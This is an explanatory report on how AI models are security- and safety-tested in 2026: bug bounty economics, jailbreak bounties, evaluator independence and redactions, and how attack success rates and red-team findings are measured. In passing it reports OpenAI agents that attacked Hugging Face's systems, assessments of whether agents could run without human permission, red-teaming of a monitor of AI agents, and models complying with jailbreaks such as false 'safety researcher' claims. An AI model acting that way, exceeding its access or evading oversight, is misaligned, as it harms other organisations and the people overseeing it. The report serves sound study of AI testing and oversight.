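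Removing the money seemed to work at first, as the number of reports dropped sharply. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable flood, so money can't have been the whole cause. From about March 2026, curl had a new problem, as reports arrived at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and most were now detailed and much better. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed 12 flaws, a record for the project. People evidently will send good reports without pay when AI makes the work easy enough. But none of the flaws confirmed in recent years was rated above medium severity, so curl's experience is little guide to whether unpaid reporters would put in the effort to find the most severe ones.

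Other programmes have struggled with bad reports too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. On 1 October Google suspended its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in the reward study, until 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes the company as saying the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid.

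A bounty can also close because researchers report too many genuine flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of donations that paid for flaws found in open-source software, stopped payments because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them, according to a HackerOne statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The software project Node.js relied on that pool, so it ended its rewards, though it still accepts reports. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* that Intel stopped paying for reported flaws in September.

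Closing a bounty program is weak evidence that a company has lost interest in its systems' flaws. It is more informative to ask whether the company still reads outside reports and who it now pays to look for flaws.

### Prices in 2026

AI bug-finding has lowered the rewards for ordinary flaws, while the top rewards for difficult attacks have held or risen. In spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in its Chrome browser to $500, and some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their former level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. At the same time, it raised the top reward for breaking into its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google said it was favouring Android flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect. For Chrome, it wanted short reports with proof that the flaw was real, because AI had made long write-ups easy to produce.

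Google may have cut its Chrome bug bounties too far. In October it quadrupled the base reward to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. Kovacs (2026) noted in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that the new rewards focused on complex memory-safety flaws.

AI can do some of the difficult work as well. In *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, Cubbins (2026) describes how the security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days. The bounty works out at more than $40,000 a day. If such attacks become routine, the price of the hardest flaws will probably fall too.

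Some serious findings now come from outside the bounty system. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for an October Chrome release, credits one critical flaw to an Anthropic employee working with Claude and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. Both entries list the reward as "N/A", while a less severe flaw earned its finder $10,000. AI companies have other reasons to look for flaws in well-known software, such as showing what their models can do.

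Total spending on bounties has nevertheless grown. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, about $36,000 each on average, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI's first bounty, launched in 2023, paid only for conventional security flaws, such as a way into other customers' accounts. It excluded problems with how OpenAI's models behaved. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's reason, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

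OpenAI has raised those payments twice since. The top reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 the company, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Part of the bonus depends on the quality of the report, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers fix the flaw.

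In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of serious misuse and safety risks through its Safety Bug Bounty, even when the risks aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One example, from the reporter Tom Quinn, is getting an AI agent to perform a harmful action at scale. The maximum payment was $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty at the time.

Safety flaws may be easier to find than security flaws, and many can't be fully fixed, so a single report may be worth less to OpenAI. The thirteenfold gap in rewards therefore doesn't prove that the company cares that much more about security. But professional bug hunters will consider the gap when deciding where to spend a month, and Google's results suggest that professionals supply many of the best findings. Google's AI bounty offered up to $20,000 when it opened, far less than its rewards for breaking into a phone.

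Developers have paid more for a "universal jailbreak", one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one that got past its filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. That year OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks.

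These rewards rise with the breadth of the attack, which is only a rough measure of severity. A prompt that reliably extracts one essential step in making a pathogen could be more dangerous than a universal method that yields ten vague answers. Paying only the first winner also discourages a second team from confirming the problem or finding another route. A bounty could instead pay for each dangerous answer according to how much it would help an attacker, with a bonus for methods that work widely.

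### Red-teamers and prize contests

In one early red-teaming exercise, Anthropic paid some crowd workers per set of conversations and others by the hour. Paying by the set rewards speed, which may be one reason crowd workers kept to the easiest harms, though their short sessions could also explain it.

Pay for experts is harder to study than bounties, because developers have to advertise bounties to attract testers but can agree on an expert's fee in private. When OpenAI invited specialists to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay them for project work but gave no rate. Without the rate and terms, outsiders can't tell whether an expert had any financial reason to keep testing after the first few findings. A developer could describe the form of payment in a system card without revealing anyone's fee.

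Prize contests can buy a lot of effort for little money. In 2025 Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest with $171,800 in prizes, and participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to act against their instructions. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, which works out to less than $3 in prizes per successful attack. Many of those attacks were presumably variations on each other, so there were far fewer distinct flaws.

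The low price also reflects how little evidence each attempt provides. If a contest scores contestants by the number of successful attacks, they do best by repeating a method that works on many targets, and a rare but dangerous failure counts for no more than a trivial one. Organisers can weight the scores by severity or reserve money for new methods. A developer could also pay a daily rate to cover slow, uncertain work, plus a bonus for each serious finding. Testers could then afford to spend a week on an attack that may fail, which few bounty hunters would risk for a top reward of $7,500.

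## Who chooses the testers and who controls publication

A bonus for serious findings does little good if the client can avoid hiring testers who find them or can keep the findings out of the report. A tester's independence depends on who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the terms of access, and who can delay or cut the report. In AI, the developer often controls all four. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer to select it, give it access, and let it publish its findings.

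### How honest testers go easy on a client

Whoever chooses the testers or controls publication can change the results without anyone lying. Suppose five testers would honestly rate the severity of the same flaw at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. Their average is 6, but a developer that has read their earlier reports can hire the one who would rate it 4.

Payment influences testers through the hope of repeat business. A test involves dozens of small judgements, such as whether to spend another day on an attack that may lead nowhere, or whether a flaw is of medium or high severity. A tester who wants next year's contract can settle each of them in the client's favour without writing anything false, and may not even notice doing so.

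Developers can influence testers through access as well as money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the non-profit accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and tokens to run them. Of the 15 reports on models that METR lists since March 2023, 12 were partnerships with developers and three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Every report on a closed model therefore depended on a developer's cooperation.

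METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this dependence affected an assessment of four AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which it used to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

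METR stands by its conclusions, and most of these choices are reasonable on their own, since a careful writer would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. But all the choices favoured the companies, and METR would probably have made fewer of them if it had not needed their cooperation. An evaluator that disclosed less could have made the same concessions without readers knowing.

Control over publication can affect a report's emphasis as well as its facts. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators six days on site and more than a thousand logs, and had the right to remove non-public information. The investigators changed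 the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from cuts they had marked. Some of the comments presumably made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell which changes corrected a mistake and which softened a criticism.

### Silence and lawsuits in computer security

Buyers of penetration tests usually choose their own testers, with the results that UK interviewees and Michel described. Bank regulators' threat-led tests are a partial exception because the regulators restrict who may carry them out.

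Bug bounties open testing to more people, but the company usually still controls publication. Many programmes on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd are private, and their terms forbid researchers to discuss a flaw without the company's consent. *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say* (Porup, 2020), published in the trade magazine CSO, reported complaints that the platforms were partly selling silence. Some delay is reasonable, since criminals could use a published flaw before the company repairs it, but silence after the repair mainly protects the company's reputation.

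In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that the drone maker DJI had left keys to its systems on a public website, which exposed customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI told him his report qualified for its top reward of $30,000. It then sent him terms that, in his view, restricted what a researcher could say and gave no protection from a lawsuit. It also sent a letter that mentioned the federal anti-hacking law. Finisterre turned down the money and published an account of the dispute. DJI replied that its terms were meant to protect confidential data and give it time to fix flaws.

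Researchers without a contract have also been sued. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students to stop them from presenting flaws in its fare cards at DEF CON. A federal judge ordered them not to speak, and the conference was over by the time another judge lifted the order. The authority had meanwhile attached the students' confidential report to its public court filing.

Many security researchers fear legal threats, although a few well-known cases don't show how common such threats are. In a 2015 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

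AI developers can also close a tester's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the usage rules meant to stop criminals also forbid much of what an independent red-teamer does. A researcher who tries to get a model to give dangerous answers looks much like someone who wants the answers, so the researcher can lose access even if the developer has no wish to silence anyone.

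### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the company being tested chooses and pays the tester comes from factories in India. Heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the ordinary system. For the others, they made several changes at once:

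- A lottery assigned the auditor to the plant.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at best about one offending plant in eight. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period were more truthful under the new one, so the change did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

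Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Honest reports were useful partly because the regulator could punish plants and tended to act against the most extreme violations.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all at once. Assigning auditors at random without rechecking their work might have achieved much less. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to AI, since many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers and nobody has shown comparable fabrication among AI evaluators.

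Rechecking would also be harder for AI. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading. To recheck a report that testers found no way past a model's safeguards, another team has to attack the model again, and if it also fails, both teams may just have missed the same flaw. Gujarat also had many auditors able to do the job, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced models. A lottery among three or four evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but each evaluator could expect to be assigned the same developer again soon.

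The lesson about incentives seems more likely to carry over. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution correctly, and they did so once an accurate report no longer put their income at risk.

### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026 two leading AI developers promised to give up control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them days later, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei also wanted developers to host embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with employee-like access.

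Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. The consulting firm will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

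Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It will pay for the work directly. But Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself said pooled or government money would be better, and that neither yet existed. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

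The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other business. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion in revenue. A small specialist would depend far more on such a client. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damaging report on Claude could unsettle customers it has advised to use Claude.

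In late September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

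The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Two ideas under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets, but it would leave each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

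Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies support part of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts. Anthropic's right of approval, even if temporary, is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control, and it applies to new evaluators, who have the least power to object.

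On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

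| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR can refuse |
| Who pays? | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too | METR, from money it raises elsewhere |
| Who sets the terms of access? | Anthropic and Accenture, with no common standard | Anthropic and METR, with no common standard |
| Who can cut the report? | Anthropic, if it treats Accenture like other new firms | Anthropic can redact non-public information but not veto conclusions |

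### What METR could publish

METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November, and they show both the value of the access and the drawbacks of the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August account of the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

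METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by a factor of less than two. Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public would probably not have learned that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded if no outsider had seen both versions.

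In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This is a lot to ask, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

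Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, had warned against this situation in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Cotra accepted that some redactions for trade secrets were unavoidable. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, though Anthropic made the cuts.

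In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, written for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The doubt is fair, because a company that can remove evidence can weaken a conclusion without changing it. Without that evidence, readers have little basis for disputing or defending METR's conclusions.

### Trade secrets and security

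Developers give two reasons for keeping evidence private. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This last argument is stronger than it may look, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up too much, publicly explaining how one company did it could increase the danger. But in that case, the evidence of risk is nearly the same as the trade secret. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A company would also have grounds to withhold more evidence as the risk grows.

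Red-team reports should be easier to publish. A developer has good reason to cut the prompt that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen, but it can still let the testers publish the hours they worked, the number of attempts and successes, and the severity of the results. None of these figures would help a terrorist or, in most cases, a competitor. METR and Redwood published a red-team exercise of this kind on 22 October. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found new vulnerabilities.

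Outsiders who have read the full text can also check whether redactions are justified. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had cut. It concluded that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that another cut made for public safety also protected the company's operational security. The same kind of check showed in November that the cuts were serious, but it did not restore the missing evidence.

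### Ways to take the decisions away from developers

Each of the main proposals takes one or two of the four decisions away from the developer, and most have some precedent.

| Proposal | What the developer gives up | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Paying the tester | Gujarat's pollution audits, and the UK's AISI |
| Licensed verification organisations | A free choice of tester | Payment-card scans, but not advanced AI models |
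| Terms agreed before access | Some control over access and publication | METR's agreements with developers |
| Legal protection for good-faith testers | The power to threaten or exclude outsiders | US federal agencies and prosecutors, and Belgium |

Taxpayers already fund AISI, so it doesn't need a developer's contract to survive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 without charging developers. But neither can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, as AISI found when Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. A pool of money would work better with a legal right of access, or at least a rule that a developer must accept whichever qualified evaluator the pool assigns. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015, after the experiment.

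Independent verification organisations would be private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. California's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have set up such a system and given some protection from lawsuits to developers that passed the checks. The legislature did not pass it that year. Supporters hope private bodies could hire experts and update their methods faster than a government agency could.

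The payment-card market shows a risk of letting developers choose among licensed verifiers. Scanning services on the industry's approved list certified a shop with security flaws, and shops can pick the most lenient service on the list. Developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient verifier if passing also protected them from lawsuits. A government could counter this by assigning verifiers itself, or by repeating some of their tests and withdrawing licences from those that miss too much.

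Contract terms are the quickest remedy because they need no new law. METR's agreements for its spring 2026 exercise gave companies no right to approve the public report, which METR called a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. A stronger contract could also require a company that withdraws to do so publicly, set a date after which the evaluator may publish, and let a neutral expert decide disputed redactions. However, evaluators have to negotiate such terms one by one, and a developer can hire a less demanding evaluator instead.

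*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a common standard with four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal is based on the finding that even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are normal in older industries. If customers or insurers asked for a particular level, a developer could no longer describe a brief, heavily restricted review in the same words as a thorough one. Someone would need to police the levels, or developers would look for the easiest auditor at each level.

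Legal protection helps researchers who have no contract. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. CISA's 2020 directive requires federal agencies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure rules. A 2023 Belgian law goes further, protecting such researchers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions, including reporting promptly and intruding no more than necessary. The American measures don't stop private companies from suing.

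Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, provided the researchers follow disclosure rules. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, so that a developer couldn't exclude its critics. OpenAI's disclosure policy already promises legal protection for security research within its rules. The promise about accounts is harder to keep because a criminal could pose as a researcher, but developers already vet customers before giving them less restricted models.

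These protections would let more people test a public product, but they would not give outsiders access to a developer's models before release. The Gujarat package is the most promising approach to pre-release testing. Developers would pay into a pool, and a regulator would assign evaluators and have some tests repeated. Nobody has tried the whole package on an AI developer. Even Illinois's audit requirement lets the developer hire its own auditor.

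## Finding quality and what a clean report proves

An independent tester who is free to publish everything can still produce a poor report. A long list of findings may be mostly trivial problems, and an empty list may mean either that the system is safe or that the test was weak. Readers need to know whether the reported findings are any good and how many flaws the testers probably missed.

### What makes a finding good

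A good finding is reproducible by others, severe enough to matter, new to the system's owner, and specific enough for an engineer to act on. "The chatbot can be manipulated" is too vague. A useful report includes the model version, the prompts and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and an explanation of what an attacker could do with the result.

For AI, reproducing a finding usually means measuring how often it occurs. A prompt that works in 40 runs out of 50 calls for a different response from one that worked once. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. A single picture of a male boss would not have been evidence of bias. The team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and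 labelled the pictures by hand.

Automated tools can measure several of these qualities. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts distinct, validated flaws per unit of time and records how severe they are, how often they recur in independent trials and how much they differ from known attacks. Experts check a sample for false positives. Without such checks, a program that produces thousands of slightly different prompts would appear highly effective.

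Novelty matters less than the other qualities. If a two-year-old jailbreak still works on a new model, the developer needs to know, even if the finding is dull to report.

### Why organisations reject reports

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 published bug bounty reports from 316 programmes on HackerOne. The organisations had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. These figures don't show the usual rejection rate, because most reports never become public.

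To list the reasons for rejection, the researchers used reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection. Many of the reasons were predictable. The reporter had not shown a reproducible problem, had repeated an earlier report, had attacked something out of scope, or had found something harmless, such as a public version number or a dummy password.

Other rejected reports described real weaknesses, but the organisation considered the risk too low to act on, had accepted the weakness in exchange for ease of use, or blamed another company's software. Each of these can be a sensible reason or an excuse, so the number of valid findings depends partly on what the system's owner decides to count as valid.

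Zheng and colleagues also found 259 pairs of reports with nearly the same content but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher platform reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 66 (25%). In the rest, the two had equal reputation scores.

One pair of reports concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real web page under a fake one so that visitors click on things they cannot see. Both contained similar demonstrations. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem reported by someone with a reputation of 8,342. Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed the report from someone with a reputation of 44 because a click on its site could not change anything sensitive.

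Kubernetes may well have been right. The same missing setting can be dangerous on a customer account page and harmless on a page of text. Pairs could come from different organisations, so different outcomes don't prove that reviewers were inconsistent. Reputation also rises when organisations accept a person's reports, so people with high scores are probably better at choosing what to report. Zheng and colleagues call their evidence of bias preliminary, which seems right.

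Software can't yet easily replace human judgement. When the researchers asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to sort the reports, it identified only 28% of the invalid ones. On information-disclosure reports, its score rose from 29% to 86% when they also gave it similar past reports and the reasons for rejecting them.

### Flaws that other people would find

A flaw is more urgent if an attacker is likely to find it too. Atefi and colleagues estimated this likelihood for the browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source code behind Chrome) by counting how often people reported a flaw that someone else had already reported.

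| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in released versions that somebody else also reported | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development versions that somebody else also reported | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Average time to repair a released version | 81 days | 74 days |
| Average time to repair a development version | 12 days | 103 days |

These percentages don't measure the chance that an attacker would ever find a flaw, because a flaw can't be rediscovered after it is repaired. The higher Chromium figure for released versions partly reflects slower repairs and many more outside reporters (1,297 against 198). Taking all this into account, Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in released versions are harder to find, presumably because testers have already removed many of the easy ones.

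Rediscoveries clustered in the first few days after the original report and then became rare. This suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, so several people find them at about the same time, while others can stay hidden for long periods. A team that finds only what everybody else finds has probably not searched beyond the easy flaws.

Outsiders also found different flaws from the browsers' own teams. Chromium's staff most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already freed. About 79% of outside reports concerned released versions, compared with 50% of internal ones. In Firefox, the most common type of error was the same for both groups, but the overall mix differed.

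This is good evidence for using both staff and outsiders, but weaker evidence that either group finds the flaws attackers use, because the researchers could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. AI developers could collect similar evidence by recording how often separate red teams report the same jailbreak.

### 674 attacks in three hours

Automation has made it easy to produce findings in bulk. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a system built by their company, Dreadnode. A tester states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the results. In a demonstration against Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, the system ran 674 attacks in about three hours and reported an 85% success rate and 232 critical findings.

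The 85% is the number of findings, 573, divided by the number of attacks. But the system's own labels show fewer successes:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| The model complied fully | 401 | 59.5% |
| The model complied partly | 20 | 3.0% |
| The model refused | 253 | 37.5% |

The model complied at least partly in 421 attacks. If each finding came from one attack, at least 152 of the 573 findings were refusals. The system rated the same number of findings as low severity. The success rate was about 60% when counting only full compliance.

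The number of critical findings is hard to interpret too. All the attacks came from 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware, so there were about ten attacks and more than three critical findings per goal. One weakness, such as obeying anyone who claims to be a safety researcher, could account for dozens of critical findings, so a developer might have as few as five problems to fix or as many as 200.

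The system rated severity by combining the type of goal with a score for how fully the model complied. The severity rating doesn't measure whether the ransomware would run or whether the instructions would help anyone who could use a search engine. Kimi K2, a language model, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

The software then automatically labelled each finding with the matching entries in security and risk frameworks, including NIST's, based on the type of goal and attack. It can export everything as a PDF for executives and compliance staff. A company that only needed proof of a test could get a professional-looking document in an afternoon, much as clients in the UK study got a scanner's output as a PDF.

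The demonstration found serious failures, including detailed instructions for self-harm. Each finding links to the full conversation, so a person can check it and change its severity, and the totals are then recalculated. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate. Three hours of automated attacks seem like a good start to a test, if someone then groups the findings by cause and checks the worst ones.

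### Attempts, goals and judges

Attack success rates can differ greatly even when two models are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published rates are really the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

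1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers gave their own attack 392 tries at each goal and reported 89% success, against 31% for a rival attack that they judged on one reply per goal.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to make a model comply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, with its randomness turned up. With 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, although the two studies used different judges. A tester can therefore raise the success rate by trying more often, and a developer can lower it by reporting only first attempts. Either figure can be honest if the report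 includes the number of tries.

The choice of goals also matters. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it harms nobody, yet the answer counts as a successful attack. Testers short of time have a reason to stay with goals like these, just as crowd workers kept returning to the easiest harms.

A person or program must then decide which replies count as successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two older Llama models with 520 harmful requests each and had eight automatic judges assess the same replies. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable to attack.

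| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers, reading every reply | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged replies in which Llama 3 had refused to help make a bomb, apparently because the refusals mentioned bombs. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only 5s counted.

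False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge catches every success but also flags 2% of the failures. The measured rate will be 1% + (2% × 99%), or about 3%, which is three times the true rate.

The judges were still useful for some comparisons. Six of the eight scored the two models similarly, as the human reader did, and the gap in HarmBench's scores could have been due to chance. All eight scored a second attack, which disabled refusals inside the model, as far more successful than the first. Even a poor judge can detect a large difference in success rates, but a gap of a few percentage points between two system cards probably means nothing unless both used the same goals, number of tries and judge.

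Many researchers don't say what they count as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the judging software.

### What experienced testers value

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In their paper on that work, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the damage a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story, so readers can learn little about severity from a list of successful prompts unless they also know what people use the model for.

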